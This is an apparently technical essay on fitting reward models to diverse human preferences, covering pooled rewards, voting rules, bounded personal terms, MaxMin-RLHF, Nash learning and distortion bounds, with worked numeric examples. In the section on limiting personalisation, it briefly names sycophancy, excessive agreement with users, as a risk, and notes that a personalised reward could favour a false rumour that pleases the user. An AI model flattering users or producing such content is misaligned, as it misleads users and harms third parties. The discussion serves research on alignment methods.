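Suppose annotators compare two summaries of a long lease, one of which gives the wrong notice period. They all want the accurate summary, but some miss the mistake. If each annotator picks correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons helps in the same way. With enough comparisons, a reward trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scores the accurate summary higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Fitting a separate reward to the people who missed the mistake would train the model to give them the wrong notice period.

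Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should borrow methods from the study of voting. They cite research on voting as a way to settle factual questions, and add that a more diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

Pooling fails when most annotators make the same mistake. Suppose an amendment at the back of the lease changes the notice period and 60% of the annotators never reach it. The pooled reward is then higher for the wrong summary, and hiring more annotators only makes that result more certain. Using several rewards wouldn't help. The developer needs to check the lease or give more weight to annotators who know how to read one. Conitzer and colleagues point out that unequal weights break the democratic norm that every vote counts the same, but leave open whether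 that norm should apply to AI development.

### Agreement on the best response

People can disagree about scores and still agree about what the model should do. Suppose a user asks for a paragraph cut down to one sentence. One response does this faithfully, another leaves out the main point, and a third runs to three sentences. Annotators may disagree about which failure is worse, and a harsh marker will give lower scores than a generous one. But if they all rank the faithful sentence first, it wins every comparison and has the highest Borda score, so strong training will concentrate the model's probability on it. The order of the other two matters only under weaker training, which leaves them some probability. This doesn't hold if the reward function is too limited to reproduce a unanimous preference, as in the example of ornament and clarity.

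The agreement also has to be close to unanimous. Suppose a shop is choosing an apology to send to a customer, and 60% of annotators prefer a brief version, A, to a warm version, B. With only these two responses, A gets the higher reward. The shop then adds C, a copy of B with one clumsy sentence. The 60% rank the three A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%. The pooled reward therefore puts B first, although most annotators still like A best.

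If there are k responses and comparisons cover all pairs equally, more than 1 − 1/k of people must rank a response first to guarantee it the top Borda score. That threshold rises from two-thirds for three responses to 90% for ten. The worst case is the one in the example, where everyone who ranks the favourite first ranks the same rival second, and everyone else ranks that rival first and the favourite last.

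Language models make this problem common because they often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified loss that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Its guarantee assumes that people's preferences change only gradually between similar texts, so it may not help when two texts differ only by a clumsy sentence that everybody notices. A different voting rule could rank A first again, but people would still be split 60/40 on which response is best.

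### Prompts that state the preference

A single reward function takes the prompt as an input, so it can give the same opening a high score for one request and a low score for another. If the user asks for "a terse noir opening", readers who prefer plain prose and readers who prefer ornate prose can agree on which candidate fits better. In the three-openings example, nearly everyone should rank P first if the prompt adds "in a plain style", and O first if it adds "in an ornate style". This works only if annotators set aside their own taste and judge how well each response fits the request.

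Developers can extend the idea by giving the reward function another input. If z is a text about what the user wants, the reward becomes r(x, z, y). The text might be a standing instruction such as "keep answers short", a written profile of the user or a rubric for the task. A single function is still fitted to everyone's data, but it can rank responses differently for different users. This makes the distinction between one reward and several less clear, since the personal weights in a user-level reward are also a kind of input. In practice, users can write the text themselves, whereas developers usually have to infer the weights from users' choices.

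*PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark for personalisation, tests reward models with either a written user profile, passages retrieved from the user's history, or no personal information. Its researchers also built 10,000 training pairs. In each pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote the "better" response given the profile, while the "worse" response was written without it. This makes the data easy to produce, but no real user chose between the responses, so a reward trained on them could learn to favour any response that mentions the profile.

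The reward model in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* also takes the user's profile and context as input. It writes a critique of each reasoning step and scores the step, and the total reward is the sum of these scores. A developer can inspect the critiques when a score looks wrong.

A single model can judge responses for a user much more accurately when it is given a clear statement of what that user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question came with a rubric of about five points the user wanted covered. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. Ma and colleagues tested how often various reward models and language models chose the response that followed the rubric.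 Without any information about the user, the best model, also Gemini-3-Flash, chose it 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. With the user's profile and rubric, Gemini-3-Flash chose it 98% to 99% of the time.

The higher figure is partly a result of the test's design, because the same rubrics were used to produce the responses. The lower figure partly reflects differences in general quality. On average, human raters scored the responses that avoided the rubric 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.89 to 4.97, so a judge could often pick the right response without knowing anything about the user. The results show that one reward function can serve very different people if it is given an accurate description of what each of them wants.

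Users often don't state their preferences, so Ma and colleagues tried using ten of each user's past questions instead. Giving this history directly to existing reward models lowered their accuracy, because they had never trained on such input. Training another model to turn the history into a rubric recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Ma and colleagues also trained personalised reward models from two sizes of Meta's Llama. Adding a profile helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with the larger model but only 5 of 15 with the smaller one. A user's history is therefore useful, but it is a poor substitute for asking them what they prefer.

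Asking users what they want doesn't always work, because they may not know. Conitzer and colleagues note that methods for collecting preferences tend to assume people have well-defined ones, but in one study people became indecisive when deciding who should get a kidney. In fiction, a user may ask for a terse opening but prefer the long, atmospheric one every time. Two users may type the same request for noir without realising that one wants a first-person narrator and the other doesn't. A clarifying question helps if users can answer it. If they only recognise what they like when they see it, the developer has to learn from their choices, and a user-level reward becomes worth considering.

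### One answer for everyone

Some answers have to be the same for everyone. A swimming pool's alarm instructions must be the same for every swimmer. A rule about which dangerous requests a model refuses also has to cover everyone, since it protects nobody if people who dislike it are exempt. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a group that disagrees about restaurants can split up and eat in different places, but a government that needs one system for all its citizens can't do that without dividing the country.

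The same rule can be worded differently for different people. A swimming pool can post its rules in several languages, and a model can refuse the same request bluntly for one user and gently for another. A developer who makes the style of refusals uniform along with the rule loses variety without making the model safer.

Even when everyone has to share one answer, pooling preferences means choosing whose judgement prevails. Conitzer and colleagues show this with an example of 23 voters and three options, which could be three versions of the pool notice.

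| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count that awards two points for first place and one for second gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes. It removes C first, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.

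A third rule, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head contests. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule ignores the narrowest result, A's win over B, which puts B first. A pooled reward fitted to these voters' comparisons would favour C, as the Borda count does.

### A jury of reward functions

Giving everyone the same answer doesn't require a single reward function. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a procedure in which many people's reward functions vote on each answer:

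1. The developer collects comparisons from many people and records who made each one. From these the developer fits a small number K of shared reward functions, v_1 to v_K, and K weights for each person. Person n's reward for a response is w_n1·v_1 + … + w_nK·v_K.
2. When a prompt arrives, the language model writes a varied set of candidate responses.
3. The system draws a jury from the pool of people, and each juror's reward function ranks the candidates.
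4. A voting rule turns the rankings into a single winner, which the model gives as its answer.
5. Later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer fits weights for them, leaves the shared functions alone and adds the newcomers to the pool.

Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. In the apology example, A wins whether or not C is present. Conitzer and colleagues had already suggested simulating a vote for each prompt, and Freedman's procedure adds an efficient way to keep the jury up to date.

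Freedman also suggests retiring jurors after a set number of periods and works out how much error out-of-date jurors can add. If the distribution of people's values shifts by at most δ per period and the jury covers the last m periods, out-of-date jurors add at most (m − 1)·δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. A window of five periods therefore adds at most 2δ. A shorter window keeps the jury more current but leaves fewer jurors, so the jury may represent the population less well.

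So far, Freedman has tested the procedure only on simulated people. Six shared functions represented moral concerns such as care, authority and purity, and Freedman set the weights by hand to imitate people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Juries of 30 then chose between answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman used 200 random juries for each combination of question and population.

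Four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jurors came from all three centuries. On gender equality, when the juries were mixed, instant runoff and plurality voting (which counts only first places) most often chose the sixteenth-century juries' favourite, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the twentieth-century juries' favourite. These winners came first in only 55% to 67% of the draws, so the result also depended on which jurors were drawn.

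Unlike a pooled reward, this procedure lets a critic see who voted and how the rule combined their votes. It still depends on value judgements about who sits on the jury, which questions jurors answer and how the system counts their votes. Freedman acknowledges this and warns that an appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide unrepresentative results.

### What should stay common when taste is personal

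For many requests, only part of the response should vary with the user's preferences. Dhingra's example is a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good response offers a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy, and users may reasonably want different ones. The facts about drug interactions and the limits on dangerous doses should be the same for everyone, because a user's preferences don't change which doses are dangerous.

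People outside the conversation also need protection that doesn't depend on the user's taste. If a user wants a convincing false rumour about a neighbour, a personalised reward might score the rumour highly because it pleases the user, and the neighbour gets no chance to rate it.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose dividing control over a model's behaviour into three tiers. The top tier contains restrictions that nobody can switch off, such as those on terrorist content and threats of violence, and the company that provides the model has to enforce them. In the middle tier, that company or the maker of an application can add other restrictions and requirements, such as a house style. In the third tier, users choose whatever they like within those limits, so they might choose a sarcastic model but not one that produces hate speech.

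### A shared reward plus a bounded personal term

A developer can build this arrangement into the reward. For user i, let

R_i(x, y) = r(x, y) + p_i(x, y), with −c ≤ p_i(x, y) ≤ c.

Here r is the shared reward, p_i is the personal term, and c is the most that the personal term can add or subtract. The personal term can change the reward gap between two responses by at most 2c, so it can reverse the shared ranking only if the shared gap is smaller than 2c.

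Even a small personal term can have a large effect when the shared reward is the same for every option. Suppose the three openings have equal shared rewards and equal probabilities under the base policy, with b = 10 and c = 0.2. If a reader's personal term is 0.2 for the plain opening, 0 for the moderate one and −0.2 for the ornate one, the best policy produces the plain opening 87% of the time.

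Suppose one of two answers about painkillers recommends a dangerous dose, and its shared reward is 1 lower than the safe answer's. Even if the personal term favours the dangerous answer as strongly as it can, the safe answer's total reward is still 0.6 higher. If the base policy gives the two answers equal probability, the best policy makes the dangerous one about 400 times less likely than the safe one. A popular product would still give the dangerous answer far too often. The shared reward can therefore handle matters of degree, but the strictest limits need a filter that blocks a response altogether.

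The bound can differ between features. A developer can write the personal term as a weighted sum of features, such as length, formality and political slant, and set a separate limit on each weight. The limits can be loose for length and formality, tight for political slant and zero for accuracy.

The developer also has to keep the majority's taste out of the shared reward. The pooled reward from the three-openings example is unsuitable because it scores the moderate opening M 0.405 higher than the plain opening P. With c = 0.2, a reader who loves plain prose can raise P to 0.2 and lower M to 0.205, so M still scores higher. It is better to fit the shared reward to comparisons between responses that differ in accuracy or safety. Choice data can't determine how much of the reward should be shared, because moving an amount from everyone's personal term into the shared reward leaves every total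 unchanged.

### How far to limit personalisation

Kirk and colleagues worry that personalised models will narrow the information people see. Users can rate only the responses they get, so each round of feedback may make the next responses more like the last. Someone who praises three terse openings might never see an ornate one they would have loved. The same process can reinforce opinions. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with RLHF already repeated users' views, and they fear that personalisation would deepen political divisions. Dhingra's later review also lists sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, as a risk of personalisation.

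Personalisation also raises privacy concerns because it requires information about the user, which may be sensitive if they ask about their health. Kirk and colleagues doubt that people could enforce a right to have their data deleted from a large neural network. Storing each user's preferences as a few separate weights would make them easier to delete, although the shared parts of the reward function might still reflect that user's data. A preference that the user types into a single prompt needs no lasting record.

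Much of this case rests on analogies with social media and recommender systems, because few people were using personalised language models in early 2023. The case is also much stronger for some kinds of personalisation than for others. For example, a user who always gets short answers is unlikely to lose touch with opposing opinions. Kirk and colleagues themselves suggest that users could have complete freedom over tone and style, where the risks are low.

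The main reply is that a common standard also imposes somebody's values. Kirk and colleagues also make this point, and call it the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one well-known project, five contractors provided half the data, and in another, about 20 workers provided 80%. A model trained on such data is already personalised to its annotators. Dhingra cites several later studies in which models' default values were closest to those of the United States and Protestant Europe. Limits on personalisation can also reflect particular values. Kirk and colleagues suggest that models might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, but choosing those limits is itself a political position.

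This reply is convincing for taste and many questions of opinion, where a common standard overrules people without protecting anyone. It is much less convincing for doses and rumours. People who disagree about politics still need the same facts about a drug, and the neighbour deserves protection whatever the values of the person spreading the rumour.

Contested political questions are harder, because both the worry about narrowing and the objection to imposed values apply to them. Kirk and colleagues mention the option of requiring answers to include several viewpoints on a question such as whether to legalise cannabis, whatever the user's own opinion. The user could still choose the answer's length and tone. Someone would have to decide which viewpoints to include, and if a jury did so under a published voting rule, the decision would at least be easier to challenge than one made through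 a pooled reward.

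## What pooling costs the people it overrules

When giving everyone the same answer protects nobody, as with the opening of a story, the case for a single reward depends on how much people lose when they don't get their favourite. A developer can estimate that loss, but not from the comparisons that reward training normally uses.

### The value of a second choice

In the three-openings example, strong training on the pooled reward gives nearly everyone the moderately ornate opening M. Suppose that readers have the same tastes as the annotators, so M is the first choice of 20% and the second choice of 80%. Let a first choice be worth 1 to a reader, a second choice v and a last choice 0. The average value of M is then

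0.8v + 0.2,

while giving each reader their favourite yields 1. Pooling therefore costs 0.8(1 − v) on average, and the readers who prefer plain or ornate prose bear all of it. If v is 0.6, M yields 0.68 and readers lose about a third of what they could have had. If v is 0.95, M yields 0.96, and few developers would build a second reward function to recover the other 0.04.

The value of v also determines whether M is the best opening to give everyone. The plain opening P yields 0.4 + 0.1v, because 40% of readers put it first and 10% put it second. M does better only if v is above 2/7 (about 0.29). Below that, most readers find M nearly as bad as their last choice, but the pooled reward still ranks it first because the comparisons haven't changed.

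Rankings can't reveal v, because a reader would rank the openings P, M, O whether M was almost as good as P or barely better than O. If the reader instead scores them 9, 8 and 3 out of ten, v is (8 − 3)/(9 − 3), or about 0.83. Rescaling ratings this way removes the difference between harsh and generous markers, but it also gives a reader who hardly cares about style as much weight as one who cares a great deal.

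Stated strength of preference gives a rougher estimate. If a reader slightly prefers P to M but significantly prefers M to O, v is probably above one half. Repeated choices can also help estimate v if they follow the Bradley–Terry model. A reader who picks P over M 60% of the time and P over O 90% of the time has reward gaps of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 and ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so v is about 1 − 0.41/2.20 = 0.82.

A developer could also ask the reader to choose between getting M for certain and a gamble that gives them their favourite with probability q and their least favourite otherwise. The q at which the reader has no preference is v.

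A system that guesses a reader's taste takes the same gamble on the reader's behalf. For someone who favours P or O, a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess is worth 0, so a guess that is right with probability q is worth q on average and beats M only if q is greater than v. A fairly crude guess is good enough when v is 0.6, but the system has to be right more than 95% of the time when v is 0.95.

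The threshold is higher if the system can't recognise the readers who prefer M and gives them a plain or ornate opening too. If it picks the better of those two for them with the same accuracy q, they get qv on average instead of 1. Guessing for everyone then pays only if

q > (0.8v + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2v),

which is 0.74 when v is 0.6 and 0.97 when v is 0.95. It is safer to give M by default and guess only for readers who have given clear signs of preferring one of the extremes.

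### When one group outnumbers another

The plain and ornate camps are the same size, so the pooled reward is a compromise between them. If one camp is much larger, the pooled reward may favour that camp. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that a single reward must fail a minority with distinctive preferences.

They divide the population into groups, each with its own reward. For a group that makes up a share η of the population, they compare two policies: the best one for that group and the one that results from the pooled reward. They score both by the group's own reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy. The difference is the alignment gap, and with b as the optimisation strength, their theorem is

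gap ≥ λ · b² · ε(1 − η) / (64 · L · D²).

D is a cap on the size of the feature vectors, and λ measures how much the features vary in the direction they vary least. L is 1/c, where c is the smallest probability that the policies give any response. ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between this group and some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any of the remaining groups. For a single comparison, the distance between two groups is the difference between the shares of each group that pick the first response. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences become more unusual.

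The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in the features, data are unlimited and one group is more distinctive than the rest. If three groups all differ equally from each other, ε is zero and the theorem gives no bound for any of them, although each may still lose. The proof also assumes that the pooled reward reproduces the population's average choices exactly, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of such models.

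The proof also contains an algebra error. An earlier step shows that the group's reward weights differ from the pooled weights by at least ε(1 − η)/(4D). The bound should use the square of this quantity, but the proof squares only 4D. Since ε(1 − η) is less than 1, the printed bound is stronger than that step supports. With the whole term squared, the bound is still higher for smaller groups. In a population split 80/20 between two groups, (1 − η)² is 0.04 for the larger group and 0.64 for the smaller one, so the bound is 16 times as high for the minority.

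A developer who knows a group's reward doesn't need a bound, because the formula for the best policy gives the gap exactly:

gap = (1/b) · KL(pooled policy ‖ the group's best policy).

Suppose v is 0.6, b is 10 and the base policy gives each opening a probability of one third. If a reader's values of 1, 0.6 and 0 serve as their reward, the gap is 0.39 for both the plain camp and the ornate camp, almost the full 0.4 difference between a first choice and a second. Pooling can therefore leave readers worse off even when no group is a minority.

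### The experiments in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The pooled reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

They then used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 simulate the annotators. One group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The table shows how often a pooled reward correctly predicted each group's choices as the first group came to outnumber the second. The last column weights the two accuracies by the groups' sizes in the training data.

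| Ratio of groups | Simple answers | PhD-level answers | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the reward is less accurate than a coin toss for the smaller group. But a developer whose test data had the same 10:1 mix would measure an overall accuracy of 68.9%, slightly higher than with equal groups. The developer would see the failure only by measuring accuracy separately for each group.

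Their remedy begins by learning several reward functions. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward function for each. The method assigns every annotator to the reward function that makes their recorded choices most probable, refits each function to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This is a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The data must show which choices came from the same person, but need not show that person's group. With 30 simulated training users from each group, the method sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

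The next stage trains one policy to maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off, minus the usual penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues take this maximin objective from egalitarian theories of social choice. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

GPT-4 judged the trained models against the original Tulu 2 on 50 prompts, once by the standard of simple answers and once by the standard of PhD-level answers. The maximin policy won 57.5% of the time on the first standard and 60.0% on the second. A policy trained on a pooled reward with a 10:1 mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. The maximin rewards came from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the pooled reward trained on a 1:1 mix, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error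 of about seven percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that unequal numbers harm the smaller group, but weaker evidence that maximin training beats a pooled reward fitted to balanced data. Simulated annotators who follow a one-sentence instruction are also much easier to sort into groups than people are.

### Why maximin can't satisfy opposed users

The film-review test suits the maximin method because a short, cheerful review pleases both groups. But no explanation can be both easy for a child and impossible for anyone without a doctorate to understand. The maximin policy still won more than half its comparisons by both standards, but only against the original model, so neither group necessarily got an answer close to its favourite.

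The three openings show the limit more clearly. Suppose a policy gives P, M and O with probabilities p, m and o. The plain camp gets p + vm on average and the ornate camp gets o + vm. The average of these is

(p + o)/2 + vm,

which can't exceed the larger of one half and v. The worse-off camp can't get more than that either. When v is 0.6, the best maximin policy is to give everyone M, exactly as strong training on the pooled reward does. Learning separate rewards has gained these readers nothing, because a single policy that doesn't know who is reading still has to serve them all.

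Maximin also requires comparing reward levels between groups, which their choices don't reveal. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards changes none of its choices, but it can stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves more generally that, under mild conditions, a rule for combining people's rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data only if the rule is a weighted sum plus a constant. A developer can still use maximin after choosing a zero point, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the base policy. The zero point determines which group the training helps, so the developer should disclose it.

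### What one policy can learn from a mixed population

If everyone has to share one policy and each person counts equally, the natural target is the average of their rewards. A pooled reward doesn't generally rank responses the way this average does. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths.

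| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers the middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries have the highest average rewards, but the medium one has the highest Borda score, so the pooled reward ranks it first, even though it is preferred in only 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others. Pooling does harm here mainly by missing a large improvement. At b = 10, training on the pooled reward would raise the medium summary's probability relative to each of the others by a factor of only about 1.14 over the base policy, while training on the average reward would raise the probability of the short and long summaries relative to the medium one by a factor of about 28 each.

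The pooled ranking can also depend on which responses the developer happened to compare. In another example, two equally common types of user assign rewards to three responses. One type gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. If the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data, the pooled reward also ranks the second response highest. If it makes up 4%, the pooled reward ranks the first response highest. This change occurs even with unlimited comparisons.

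The same paper finds similar reversals in opinion surveys. When 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric car, the Borda score put "not too likely" first, although that answer ranked second or third for each political group. The average reward put "not at all likely" first. The researchers selected this question as an illustration and estimated the rewards using a standard model of choice, so the example shows that reversals can occur with real answers but not how often.

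The average reward would avoid these problems, but anonymous comparisons can't reveal how it ranks the responses. The paper proves this for any continuous model of choice, even with only two responses and two types of user. A strong preference held by a few people can produce the same vote as a weak preference held by many.

Knowing which comparisons came from the same person makes a partial correction possible. Let g be the average reward gap between two responses and V the variance of that gap across people. The share of people who prefer the first response is approximately

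σ(g) + ½ · σ″(g) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. When g is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the vote back towards 50/50 and an ordinary fit treats this as a smaller average gap. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same person, the developer can estimate V and adjust the DPO loss.

The paper also considers much richer data, in which every type of user judges every pair. Direct training can then find the best shared policy, but only with a loss that uses the pairs on which all types agree and discards the rest. The researchers prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still reliably find the best policy. They conclude that using the data efficiently requires separate reward models for different users, which must each be trained and stored. A developer may therefore need several reward models even to train one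 policy well.

### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Some patterns of preference don't fit any single score. The 23 voters choosing a pool notice produced a cycle of majorities, but three readers are enough to produce one.

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | M | O |
| 2 | M | O | P |
| 3 | O | P | M |

Each reader has a consistent ranking. But P beats M, M beats O and O beats P, each by two votes to one. No score can match all three majorities, because P would have to score higher than itself. Each opening wins half its comparisons, so the pooled reward gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts a 50/50 split on every pair, when the actual split is 67/33.

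Equal rewards leave the base policy unchanged. If the base policy gives P 80% of the time and the others 10% each, so does the trained policy. A policy that always gave O would beat it in about 62% of comparisons.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by comparing policies directly and looking for one that no rival beats more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues explain that in practice, training approaches this policy through self-play, in which the model competes against versions of itself. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to the base policy.

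Without the penalty, Nash learning gives each of the three openings one third of the time, and this mixture ties with every rival. Nash learning also avoids the Borda score's problem in the shop's apology example by choosing the brief apology with or without the clumsy copy. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies never affect the method's choice in this way, but near-copies can.

The mixture doesn't reduce the average loss from sharing a policy. Each of the three readers gets (1 + v + 0)/3 on average, which is 0.53 when v is 0.6. Giving everyone the same opening every time would produce the same average across readers, but one reader would always get their favourite and another their last choice. Nash learning spreads the loss equally. Its output varies because the readers disagree, and a reader who only wants P still gets O a third of the time.

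### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method can fall short when it sees only comparisons. They define its distortion as the largest possible value, over all populations, of

(average value of the best single policy) / (average value of the policy the method produces).

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the value that the best shared policy would give them. Each response has a value u between 0 and 1 for each person. A person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s · (u(y) − u(y′))), where s measures how reliably choices follow values and is unrelated to the optimisation strength b.

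If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited data. Nash learning achieves this figure. For a pooled reward without a penalty for leaving the base policy, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of the figure. They also show that for large s it is at least about s, or twice the distortion of Nash learning.

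| s | How often a response worth 1 beats one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for a pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because their frequencies carry less information about how much people care. When choices are noisy, someone who strongly prefers a response picks it noticeably more often than someone with a mild preference. When choices are reliable, both people pick it almost every time.

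An example based on Gölz and colleagues' proof shows where the loss comes from. Let s be 10, and suppose that 4.76% of readers get a value of 1 from one strange opening and 0 from any other. The rest get 0.01 from every ordinary opening and 0 from the strange one. The minority's nearly certain votes then balance the majority's weak preference, so every comparison between openings splits 50/50. The strange opening has an average value of 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 average of each ordinary one, but no method can tell from the votes which opening is more valuable.

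The proofs of the upper bounds replace the logistic curve with straight lines to relate votes to average values, which introduces some error. The proof for Nash learning compares the learned policy directly with the best policy, so this error enters once. The proof for a pooled reward compares each of these policies with other responses, so the error enters twice.

A pooled reward can do far worse when training has to stay close to the base policy. Suppose nearly everyone gets 1 from response C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while two people in 10,000 get 1 from B and nothing from the others. With s at 10, B beats C slightly more often than A does, because of those two people. If the data consist almost entirely of comparisons with C, the pooled reward ranks B above A. This does no harm if the model can give C. But if the base policy almost never produces C, and training can't move far enough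 to change that, the model can only give A or B. It will give B, although A is worth about 500 times as much on average.

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning keeps its guarantee in such cases, relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the base policy. Their example depends on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the model can give. They leave open how badly a pooled reward can do when the two match, but the example is a good reason to collect comparisons of the model's own responses.

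### From worst cases to measured losses

These are worst cases, and distortion will be lower in most populations. Distortion also compares a policy only with the best single policy, so it doesn't measure how much people lose by sharing one, which matters to a developer choosing between one reward and several. With three openings and v at 0.6, giving everyone M has a distortion of 1 because no shared policy does better, but readers still lose 0.32 compared with getting their favourites.

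*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) examines what can be gained by giving a policy each user's group memberships. In its simplest example, half the users value only one response and half value only the other. Any single policy for all users yields an average value of one half. A policy that is given each user's type yields 1, so it beats the benchmark and has a distortion of one half.

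Brodkey and colleagues tested the idea on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the rescaled ratings as values. They generated one comparison from each training participant's ratings, trained several methods on those comparisons and evaluated them on other participants' ratings. One method learned a mixture of coffees for each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise, and blended the mixtures for people who belonged to more than one group. The other methods served everyone the same mixture. They limited how far any mixture could move from serving the four coffees equally often.

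For the worst-off group, the method that used group membership had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The best fixed mixture for that group would have given it about 28% more value than Nash learning did. Serving the coffees at random had a distortion of only 1.12. Compared with the random mixture, Nash learning raised the population average but left several groups worse off.

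Brodkey and colleagues repeated the test with six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers while playing sixteen personas. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with group information and 1.36 with Nash learning. Choosing at random was much worse this time, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

The coffee result is more informative because the ratings came from people, although the comparisons were simulated. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so other groupings might gain less. In their theory, the gain depends on how closely group membership is related to taste. If everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the data grow. Knowing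 group membership can't improve on the worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for a single policy if membership is unrelated to taste.

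## How finely to divide users

When a shared answer serves readers too poorly, the developer has to decide how many people should share each reward function. A reward fitted to one person's choices would reflect that person's taste, but most users will supply only a handful of comparisons. A pooled reward has plenty of data, but it's wrong for anyone whose taste is unusual.

A simple model shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose readers' true scores for how much they like ornate prose are normally distributed, with a variance of 0.1 around an average that the developer knows. Each observation of a reader equals their true score plus normal noise with a variance of 1. If the developer uses the population average for everyone, the mean squared error is 0.1, however much data arrives. If the developer uses only a reader's own n observations, the error is 1/n, so the two methods break even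 at n = 10.

The best estimate combines them:

(10 × population average + n × reader's own average) / (10 + n).

This treats the population average as if it were worth ten observations of the reader, and its error is 1/(10 + n).

| Observations of the reader | Population average | Reader's own data | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.033 |

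Suppose, in the same model, that sorting readers by favourite genre accounts for half the variance between them. The group average then has an error of 0.05, and combining it with n observations from the reader reduces the error to 1/(20 + n), or 0.04 after five observations. Knowing a reader's group helps most when they are new and less as their own data accumulate.

These numbers are illustrative, and real rewards are harder to learn. A choice between two responses carries less information than a direct measurement of someone's taste. If choices are close to 50/50, the error in an estimated reward gap is about 4/n, which raises the break-even point from 10 observations to 40 comparisons. A reward function also has many features to learn, not just ornament. Practical methods therefore share most of the reward between users and personalise a small part of it.

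### What sharing saves

*Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for this kind of sharing. A pretrained network turns each response into d feature values. A shared function ψ, learned from everyone's choices, reduces them to k values, where k is much smaller than d. User i's reward is the weighted sum θ_i · ψ, where θ_i contains that user's k weights.

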